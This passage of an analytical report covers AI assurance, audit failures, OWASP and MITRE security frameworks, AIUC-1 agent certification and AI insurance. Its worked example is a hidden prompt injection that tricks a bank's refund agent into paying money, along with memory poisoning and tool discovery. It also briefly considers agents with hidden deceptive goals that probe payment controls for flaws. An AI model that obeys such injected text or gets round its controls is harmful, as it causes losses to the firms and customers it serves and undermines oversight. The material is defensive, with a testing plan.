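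Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company told critics that customers could choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. In April Kaushik blamed a "targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought the service under false pretences. He also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered every customer a free re-audit from a new network of auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

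Neither the removal nor the offer proves fraud. In May 2026, lawyers at Jackson Lewis wrote in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* that the situation was still unfolding. They suspected that such practices were not the norm but saw no way to tell how common they were.

DeepDelver's story is somewhat easier to believe where it reflects badly on the writer's own company. The company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and some large customers accepted its SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for the penetration test (a simulated attack by security specialists) and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had the test done, so it couldn't answer honestly, and it lost several sales. A buyer may therefore learn more by asking for one underlying document than by accepting the report unread.

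The price was another warning sign. DeepDelver recalls a quote that fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour.

The files concerned information security and none was an AI certificate, but a vendor seeking one can also use software to gather evidence.

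### How audits fail, and what helps

Because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, a strict firm can lose business to a lenient one. In February 2026, before the Delve story broke, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported CPAs' concern that high-volume SOC work was reducing quality and objectivity.

Accreditation is the main outside check on certification bodies. Accounting firms have peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of a firm's work. Enrolled firms undergo review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). New York law has required every firm that provides attest services to take part since 2017, when legislators removed an exemption for small firms (New York State Education Department, 2026).

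Peer review has gaps. The AICPA's public database shows when a firm had its last review, but the firm can hide the rating, according to *AICPA peer review*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe. A new firm's first review normally falls due 18 months after enrolment, so it may sign many reports before anyone checks one. The bank can ask for the full peer review report, as the accounting firm Plante Moran recommends in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026).

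Rotating auditors helps with the same conflict. An auditor that will be replaced in three years has less to gain from pleasing the client, and its successor may notice problems it let pass. But the new firm has to learn the system from scratch, which is expensive when few auditors understand AI. Alternatively, the bank could choose the auditor and make the vendor pay, if it has enough bargaining power.

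Liability would give the auditor a reason to be careful no matter who pays for the audit. But a SOC 2 report is addressed to a restricted group of readers, and an auditor may have little legal duty to anyone outside that group. The Jackson Lewis lawyers note that if a report proves flawed, the liability may fall on the organisations that relied on it. The bank can ask the auditor to confirm in writing that the bank is entitled to rely on the report, and find out whether the auditor is insured against claims over a flawed report.

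Selling advice together with an audit creates another conflict of interest, because auditors then judge their own firm's suggestions. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits this for certifiers, and accreditation bodies can enforce the ban. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* offers certification audits and "implementation support" on the same page. A firm may sell the two services to different clients, so this isn't evidence of a breach, but a buyer should confirm which one it is getting. The Big Four face the same conflict on a larger scale if their consultants helped install the system their auditors examine.

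Payments from software vendors are harder for the bank to see. A compliance platform may send an auditor dozens of clients, which gives the auditor a reason to accept whatever evidence the platform produces. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* tells accountants to look closely at contract terms that give a tool provider control over their judgement, income or access to evidence. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* advises companies to ask prospective auditors about such ties, because the audited company suffers when a report loses credibility. KPMG competes with the cheap, fast firms it warns about, but its advice is sound.

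An honest audit can be worthless if it covers the wrong systems or the wrong period. A SOC 2 report may "carve out" suppliers, meaning the auditor doesn't test their controls. If the refund agent's vendor carves out its model provider, the report contains no test of the part that generates the agent's decisions. Similarly, a report covering January to March leaves out a model the vendor adopted in June.

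Public audit reports would let outsiders compare scope and results and easily spot copied text. But full reports can contain details that would help an attacker, such as the network diagrams in the leaked Delve drafts. A vendor could publish the opinion, scope, period and failed tests, and keep the diagrams private.

Auditors need to check automated evidence independently. They can draw records directly from the vendor's systems, choose the samples and write the tests without the platform's help. The AICPA has also changed its instructions to peer reviewers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When reviewers find warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines, they should select several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes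 and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they fail professional standards in material respects. Five files should be enough to detect copying, because a firm that copies its reports is likely to copy nearly all of them. From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms with SOC 2 practices.

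Of an auditor's possible failings, a lack of machine-learning skill takes the longest to fix. An auditor who can't tell a sound test from a poor one may approve the poor one in good faith. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that AI auditors need to know about risks, law and the client's sector, and that those in technical roles need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train their own staff because useful courses are scarce and expensive.

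AI governance tools can also mislead. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 per cent of them may use metrics that could cause harm. An Imperial College London study of AI assurance in defence and security suggests that buyers often lack the skills to notice, since skills shortages inside government are one reason it hires outside assurers.

The UK government plans to build an AI auditing profession first. It considered certifying audit methods, but best practice is still changing, and a certificate could fix a method in place before experts agree on it. Certification can also be slow. Companies seeking approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, waited six months to a year on average. Accrediting assurance firms seemed promising but premature, because few standards exist to accredit them against.

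A consortium will therefore write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification or registration to follow. By June 2026 the computing institute BCS was leading the work on the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Until a register exists, the bank can ask who will be on the audit team and what AI systems they have tested.

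Auditing for catastrophic risks from frontier AI requires more specialised auditors, such as METR and AVERI. The UK government says market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. It has set aside £11 million for methods that address the risks of highly capable AI, equal to about 1 per cent of what the British assurance market added to the economy in 2024.

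## Using security frameworks to choose controls for an AI system

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the vendor of the bank's refund agent choose its own controls, so the vendor may have no control against an attack it has never heard of, and its auditor may not notice. Free frameworks from several organisations make such gaps less likely. Anyone can adopt them without telling the publisher, so a vendor's claim to "follow OWASP" or "align with NIST" means little until a customer or auditor checks it.

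| Framework | What it contains | Edition | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ranked security risks | August 2026 | 10 risks |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks of AI that takes actions | December 2025 | 10 risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and methods | July 2026 | 16 tactics; 101 techniques as of May |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls to put in place | July 2025 (first edition) | 243 control objectives in 18 domains |
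| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process for managing AI risk | January 2023 | 4 functions in 19 categories |

### Who writes the lists, and how they revise them

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) on 3 August 2026. The ten risks, in order, are:

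1. prompt injection (input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend);
2. sensitive information disclosure;
3. excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than the job needs);
4. supply chain;
5. data and model poisoning;
6. unbounded consumption (running up computing costs);
7. misinformation;
8. hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions the user isn't meant to see);
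9. vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the indexes a model uses to look up documents);
10. improper output handling.

OWASP used to rank the risks mainly by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 it added 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells security-testing software. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, but the vote could still put it first. For example, a hypothetical risk that scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 0 on incidents has a weighted score of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, higher than a risk that scores 7 on both.

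OWASP says vulnerability databases record few successful prompt injection attacks because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but these databases mostly record flaws in software products, and a bank that lost money to a trick message would have little reason to file an entry. The low count could also mean that voters overrate the risk.

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. OWASP defines it as wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person or another program, such as when an agent misstates a refund policy. The gap between the two rankings is probably the new edition's most useful finding for ordinary reliability risk. Companies that sell security products sponsor the project and some of their staff help run it, which may tilt the vote towards attacks and away from plain mistakes.

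OWASP has one list for LLMs used as one component of an application and a separate list for agents, which use tools, remember earlier sessions and trigger events in other systems. OWASP (2025) wrote its entries in response to real incidents, including one in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federal research centres, publishes ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. A vendor with a small budget could start by defending against the realized techniques.

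MITRE's ATLAS listed 101 attack techniques in its May release (MITRE, 2026), up from 66 in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE was also cataloguing faster, so the increase of about 50 per cent may not reflect an equal rise in new attack methods. It now issues a release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Sixteen companies contributed to the latest phase of work, including five banks, among them JPMorganChase and Lloyds. ATLAS also had 42 case studies of attacks by November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

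The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes the AI Controls Matrix, which lists objectives that a company's controls should meet. Most of its domains come from the alliance's older matrix for cloud computing, but the one on model security is new. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the AI Controls Matrix and two NIST documents, so a vendor can start from a risk and look up the relevant controls.

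### A hidden instruction to pay a refund

A customer writes to the refund agent about a late parcel. The message contains text, easy for a person to miss when skimming, that tells the agent to pay a refund the customer isn't owed. The agent's model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, so it may treat the customer's text as an instruction.

| Framework | Where the attack appears | What the bank learns |
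|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt Injection; Excessive Agency | The message fools the model, but the loss comes from the agent's power to pay |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | The attacker has replaced the agent's task with another one |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | The attacker's method, and what may come before and after it |
| AI Controls Matrix | Application security, access management and logging domains | What the vendor should build |

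The OWASP entries are broad. In the version of Agent Goal Hijack given by LatticeFlow, which sells AI testing, the causes range from prompt injection to forged messages between agents, and the results include financial loss. A vendor could honestly mark that entry as addressed after dealing with only one of those causes.

ATLAS also covers the other steps of the attack. Before sending the message, the attacker might ask the agent what tools it has, which MITRE (2026) lists as Discover AI Agent Configuration. If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, the attacker might get the false instruction stored there, a technique MITRE calls AI Agent Context Poisoning. The payment falls under the tactic Impact, where MITRE warns that a business process can look fine after an attacker has altered it. The bank therefore has three more things to check: questions about tools in the chat logs, the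 agent's memory, and refunds that look normal but match no returned goods.

The best control is to take away the agent's power to pay. The agent instead sends a request to an ordinary program, which looks up the order and issues a refund only if the order qualifies and hasn't been refunded, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the money goes back to the original card. In the matrix, this falls mostly under access management, which includes the principle of giving each user or program only the permissions it needs. A staff member approves any refund above, say, $200. The vendor logs each request with the message that led to it.

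The vendor could filter messages for suspicious instructions, but it shouldn't rely on the filter. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and an attacker sends 100 different messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. OWASP, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can do when that happens. In September OWASP (2026) took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated project for enforcing such limits while an agent is running.

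### Testing whether the control works

A written rule that the payment program refuses ineligible orders is only a claim. The vendor can test it in a copy of the system that moves no real money:

1. With the payment check switched off, send 200 messages containing hidden instructions. Suppose 30 produce a refund.
2. Switch the check on and send the same messages. None should produce a refund.
3. Send 200 genuine requests, nearly all of which should succeed. A system that refuses everyone would also pass step 2.
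4. Skip the model and send ineligible requests directly to the payment program from the agent's account. It should refuse every one.

Step 1 is needed because a clean result in step 2 could otherwise mean that the model would have ignored the messages even without the control. If the vendor switches models, it would have to repeat steps 1 to 3. Step 4 assumes that the attacker has fooled the model completely, so its result stays valid as long as the payment program and the agent's permissions stay the same.

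MITRE has been building tools for repeating such attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe a scenario for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the tester choose the model. They planned to release it publicly. With something similar, the vendor could rerun the messages whenever it changed its model, and the bank could ask for the results.

### The NIST framework after the change of administration

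The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under its four functions, the bank would name someone responsible for the refund agent's losses (govern), describe who uses the agent and who could be hurt (map), run tests like those above (measure) and decide whether to fix, limit or switch off the agent (manage). Neither the framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a maximum error rate, but only ISO/IEC 42001 was written for certification.

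NIST adapts the framework to particular uses through documents called profiles. The main one, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024), covers 12 risks, including information security, confabulation (confident false answers) and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

NIST wrote the profile under Executive Order 14110, but revoking the order didn't withdraw the profile or the framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. OWASP still mapped its August 2026 list to both documents. Removing the word "misinformation" needn't weaken the advice on wrong refunds, because the profile covers false answers separately as confabulation. Cutting the material on bias would matter more to a bank that uses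 AI to decide on loans.

### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. The defence also covers violations a company finds through testing, including deliberate attacks on its own system. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

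The defence is narrow because the Act mainly bans intentional wrongs, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A bank whose AI agent pays the wrong refund hasn't broken the Act, so the defence doesn't help it. Nor does the defence protect against a customer's ordinary claim for breach of contract.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covers systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as those on loans and jobs, and requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that finds and corrects a violation has a defence if it otherwise complies with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has some legal value, though the company would still have to prove that it followed the standard in practice.

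The Colorado defence has been hard to plan around because legislators postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it. A company should check the Act's current text and start date before relying on the defence.

State laws like these give companies a reason to adopt a voluntary federal framework even when the federal government doesn't promote it. But that incentive is limited by what the laws require, and neither Act requires companies to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

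### What is known about use

OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list within 48 hours and more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These self-reported figures measure interest but don't show whether anyone changed their practice after reading the list.

The contributing banks are better evidence, because they had staff work on ATLAS. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, has a page in its AI governance framework titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that refers readers to the agentic list. So some competitors of the refund agent's bank probably know these documents.

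In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated ATLAS "Assess", which means worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". It had found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. Thoughtworks has less at stake than the lists' publishers or the companies selling tools based on them, but its finding comes from one firm's experience, not a survey.

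Download counts and endorsements don't show how many companies added a control because of a framework, or how many attacks those controls stopped. A useful independent survey would ask companies to name the control and provide its test result, because companies that have only read the NIST framework might say they use it.

### When the model itself is the danger

OWASP and MITRE mostly treat an AI system as something to protect from attackers. MITRE describes most of its 16 tactics by what "the adversary", a person or group, is trying to do. This works well for the refund agent, where the danger is a dishonest customer. Frontier catastrophic risk also includes a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and a model that does exactly what a dangerous user asks.

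Rogue Agents (ASI10), on the agentic list, is the entry that comes closest to describing a misaligned model. Auth0, which sells identity software, summarises it as compromised agents that act outside their intended scope or pursue "hidden, deceptive goals". "Compromised" suggests that somebody interfered with the agent, but a model could also acquire such goals in training. Excessive Agency may be a more useful entry, because limits on tools and permissions work whatever causes the model's behaviour. The payment program refuses an ineligible refund whether a customer tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

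A more capable model weakens that protection. If the payment program refuses a request, a refund agent that can only write messages can't do much about it. But a model skilled at finding software flaws might look for one in the payment program, so the tester would need to give the model the chance to try. The four-step test above doesn't do this because the tester supplies the hidden instructions, so a clean result is no evidence about what the model would attempt unprompted.

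The frameworks help even less when the danger comes from the user. OWASP's prompt injection entry arguably applies when someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a pathogen. But if the model explains it without being tricked, nobody has attacked the system, and none of the ten headings on OWASP's LLM list describes the problem, though the NIST profile includes it. A frontier developer would have to address it by testing the model's knowledge, training it to refuse and monitoring for dangerous requests. The bank can't do any of this for a model it only rents through its vendor.

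Some security work treats AI as the attacker's tool. For example, ATLAS includes a technique for generating deepfakes. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a year of Anthropic's investigations to match attackers' uses of AI to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of cyberattack methods. They shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. This work helps potential targets decide what to defend against, but it doesn't help developers decide how much assistance to attackers is too much or when to hold back a model.

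## Certifying an AI agent

Even if the vendor of the refund agent adopts every control that OWASP and MITRE recommend, the bank has only the vendor's word that they work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds little evidence, because its auditor examines how the vendor manages its AI work. In product certification, an outsider tests a named agent, and the vendor gets the certificate only if the agent passes.

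Trout and colleagues use cars to explain the difference between checking that a safeguard exists and measuring how well it works. One inspector checks whether a car has brakes, while another checks that it stops within a set distance. For an agent, the equivalent of the stopping test is counting how many attacks succeed in a standard set of tests. Trout and colleagues also compare how four documents deal with confident false answers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention them. The AI Controls Matrix covers them only through a general control on checking outputs. The NIST framework's generative AI profile names the problem and recommends safeguards. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and requires the agent to pass an outside test.

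A product certificate has a narrower scope, though. If the vendor launches a second agent, the first agent's certificate provides no evidence about it.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, which tests frontier models. AIUC planned from the start to offer a standard, audits and insurance together.

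LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version. They fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. All seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how the standard would apply to an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The paper responds to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The vendor would show how it restricts the agent to approved tools (D003.1), limits the number or value of transactions (D003.2) and logs each use of a tool (D003.3). It could add human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4). A tester would then try to make the agent act outside its authority (D004.1).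 The bank, not the tester, would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most organisations:

1. The vendor chooses which agents to certify.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards.
3. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents.
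5. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC then issues the certificate, which is valid for 12 months if the agent is retested at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor on 3 February. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, after AIUC had watched it audit the customer-service company Cresta. Sensiba had earlier named four other firms in the scheme: Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. The scheme's auditors are accredited by AIUC itself, not by a national body such as ANAB.

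AIUC revises the standard every quarter, whereas Trout and colleagues expect ISO/IEC 42001 to change about once in five years. The revision for the third quarter of 2026 dealt with coding agents. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), written with AIUC in May, had already discussed them. Lovable's platform lets people build software by describing it. Frequent revision keeps the tests closer to current attacks, but certificates issued nine months apart may rest on different requirements. A buyer comparing two vendors should ask which edition of the standard each certificate used, as well as its date.

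### The ElevenLabs certificate and policy

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents answer phones, sell products and schedule appointments, and customers have deployed over three million of them. ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers financial loss from false answers and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

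ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but doesn't say how many they failed or what score they needed to pass. The tests averaged about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed all 417 in one category, their true failure rate against similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming independent tests. That would be a good result for a voice agent that takes bookings, but at that rate a fraudster who called several hundred times would probably succeed at least once.

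The announcement also doesn't name a separate auditor. Schellman had become the first authorised auditor only eight days earlier, so a buyer could reasonably ask who reviewed the evidence.

Customers write their own instructions for these agents and connect them to their own systems. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the rest in four weeks for an agent that handles property inquiries. A bank that built its refund agent on the platform would therefore need its own certificate. It would also need to check whether the policy covers its agent, because Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes cover for agents "deployed by customers" but doesn't specify whether that includes all three million.

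Several other companies have since announced certificates. The automation company UiPath announced one in March, after more than 2,000 test scenarios, and Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, followed in May (Fieldguide, 2026). *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting-software company announced its own on 18 November. All three claim to be the first in their category, but the categories are narrow. Fieldguide's is AI platforms for audit and advisory work. The claims show that companies think the certificate helps them sell, and suggest that few competitors have one yet.

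### STAR for AI and HITRUST

The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in 2025, based on its AI Controls Matrix. At the entry level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and the alliance publishes the answers in a registry. The higher level also requires outside certification, including to ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues describe the scheme as very detailed on technical safeguards and focused mainly on cybersecurity, especially cloud security.

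HITRUST, an American organisation that began in healthcare security, has offered an AI security certification since late 2024. A company adds it to one of HITRUST's general security certificates. An outside assessor checks the controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing the certificate. Schellman and Sensiba sell both HITRUST assessments and AIUC-1 audits.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who checks | Validity | What outsiders can see |
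|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Named agents | AIUC tests; an auditor reviews the evidence | 12 months, with quarterly tests | Mostly company announcements |
| STAR for AI | A company's controls for its AI services | The company itself; a certifier at the higher level | Three years for the ISO/IEC 42001 part, with annual audits | Entries in a public registry |
| HITRUST AI security | Security controls around a deployed AI system | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | One or two years, depending on the main certificate | A certificate; the company decides who gets the report |
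| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Three years, with annual audits | A certificate with a scope line |

Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI and the NIST framework, and found that only AIUC-1 sets a required test score. Three of them work for AIUC, which they disclose. They say they relied only on each standard's published text, and they describe AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than the others. The finding about test scores is easy to check and probably right. A pass mark is useful to the bank only if the bank can see both the mark and the score.

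STAR for AI provides weaker evidence about behaviour but is more open, since anyone can read a company's answers and compare them with a competitor's. The bank could use the registry to narrow its list of vendors, then ask the finalists for test results.

### Two requirements on catastrophic misuse

Two requirements in AIUC-1's society domain relate to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a template from Aguardic, which sells policy-enforcement software, lists them as F001, on cyberattacks, and F002, on catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

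As CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarizes it, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against each. The "or" weakens the requirement considerably, since the refund agent's vendor could perhaps satisfy F002 by filing its model provider's description of how the model refuses questions about pathogens. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers that documentation alone can meet some requirements in the safety and society domains, and advises them to ask what testing took place.

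Relying on the provider's documents is sensible for a refund agent, since its vendor can't retrain the model. But it leaves the evidence about weapons with the frontier developer, and Trout and colleagues state that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model providers. The titles of both requirements also refer only to people misusing a system, so they don't cover a model that evades its developer's control without anyone's help.

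Certified companies say little about the part of the certification that covers society. ElevenLabs lists security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability as the areas tested but omits society, although Insurtech Insights includes societal impact in its report on the same certificate. UiPath and Fieldguide mention data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention. Their customers are probably asking about these areas, and have little reason to ask about risks such as nerve agents when they are buying software for tasks like processing invoices.

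### The Underwriters Laboratories precedent

AIUC's founders often cite electricity as a precedent. In 1894, property insurers facing a new fire hazard founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. The law didn't require the UL mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it. UL still does this work, though insurers no longer fund it. Kvist told Goldman that car companies don't run the crash tests, and that AI agents need similar independent bodies.

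Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, a circuit breaker that cuts the power when damaged wiring starts to spark. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996. The US electrical code required the breakers from 1999. Government engineers estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The breakers probably contributed, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of newer wiring or safer appliances.

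The example also depends on government. UL, a private body, developed the standard, but builders had to install the breaker because the electrical code, which public authorities enforce, required it. Trout and colleagues make the same point when they describe codification as the stage at which private standards mature. The precedent therefore supports the idea that a private body founded by insurers can write a useful safety standard, but it is much weaker support for the idea that a standard can spread to everyone without legal backing.

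Electrical faults are also easier to test. An engineer can overload a cable on a bench, watch the insulation melt and get the same result the next day, and a cable that passed in January is the same cable in June. Agents can respond differently to the same request, and the vendor may replace the underlying model. If the vendor changes models at the start of every month and AIUC tests once a quarter, AIUC never tests two of every three versions that customers use. Unlike short circuits, fraudsters will also study an agent's safeguards and look for ways around them.

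Trout and colleagues accept that the analogy is imperfect, mainly because agents change so fast, and say that standards for agents must also change much faster. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board goes further, recommending that banks reassess an agent after any material change, including changes to its model, instructions, tools, spending authority or number of users. A bank that can show a change affects only part of the system can retest just that part. The bank could copy this list of changes into its contract with the vendor and demand a new test after each one, without waiting for the quarter to end.

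Some parts of an agent behave predictably, like electrical equipment. A payment program that blocks refunds above the purchase price will block them every time, whatever the model outputs. UL-style certification suits that kind of control well, because the result lasts until someone changes the program, but it suits the model's judgement much less well.

### One company in several roles

According to Zeltser, AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors and, according to Schellman, finds problems and helps vendors fix them before it runs the tests. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from advising the clients they certify. That rule doesn't apply to AIUC-1, but AIUC still has the conflict of interest the rule is meant to prevent, because it has an interest in finding that its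 own advice worked.

Zeltser considers credit rating the closest precedent. Companies paid agencies to rate them, and the arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders answer that the insurance business corrects the incentive, because AIUC pays if it certifies a bad agent and the agent causes losses. A rating agency had no such stake in the bonds it rated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument about frontier developers. It holds that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment.

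How well this answer works depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and that other insurers back them. A single $50 million claim would be more than three times what AIUC had raised at its launch, so most of the money would presumably come from those insurers. AIUC would still suffer, because insurers that lost money on its certificates would stop backing its policies, but this threat to its future business is much like the threat to an auditor's reputation.

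This answer also applies only if the vendor has bought the insurance. A vendor can hold a certificate without it, and AIUC then has no claim to pay if the agent fails. The bank should ask whether an insurer has covered this agent, for how much, and what share of a loss AIUC would bear. If AIUC would bear none, the insurer's own checks are better evidence than the certificate.

AIUC could reduce the conflict by handing some of its roles to others. An outside auditor already does the audit, but the vendor chooses and pays that auditor, who also needs AIUC's accreditation. Some certified companies have ties to the standard too. UiPath helped write it, and Fieldguide's software supports audits against it.

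The most promising change came on 19 October 2026, when the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC on a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The accounting profession has its own ethics rules and peer review, which AIUC doesn't control, but those safeguards apply to the accountants, not to AIUC. If AIUC still runs the attacks and sets the pass mark, a buyer of the joint certificate has to trust AIUC for the part that goes beyond an ordinary SOC 2 report.

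## Reading an AI exclusion in an insurance policy

Few companies have bought a policy written for AI, as ElevenLabs did. But the bank and the vendor of its refund agent already have ordinary business insurance, some of which might pay for harm the agent causes. Since 2025 many insurers have been preparing AI exclusions, clauses that name losses they won't pay for. An insurer usually adds an exclusion through an endorsement, an amendment to the policy, often at renewal.

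### Ordinary policies that don't mention AI

An article in National Law Review lists the policies most likely to pay for an AI loss and the objections an insurer could raise.

| Policy | What it normally covers | An AI loss it might pay for | How the insurer might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, Coverage A | Bodily injury and property damage from an accident | A robot hits a visitor | The harm wasn't an accident in the policy's sense |
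| General liability, Coverage B | "Personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | A chatbot defames a business | The chatbot's answer wasn't advertising |
| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Clients' losses from mistakes in a service | An AI tool gives a client bad advice | Relying on AI isn't professional judgement |
| Cyber | Data breaches and privacy violations | An agent leaks customer records | A newer clause excludes some AI risks |
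| Directors' and officers' | Claims against executives over how they run the company | Executives mislead investors about AI | Lawyers expect some of the first court disputes here |

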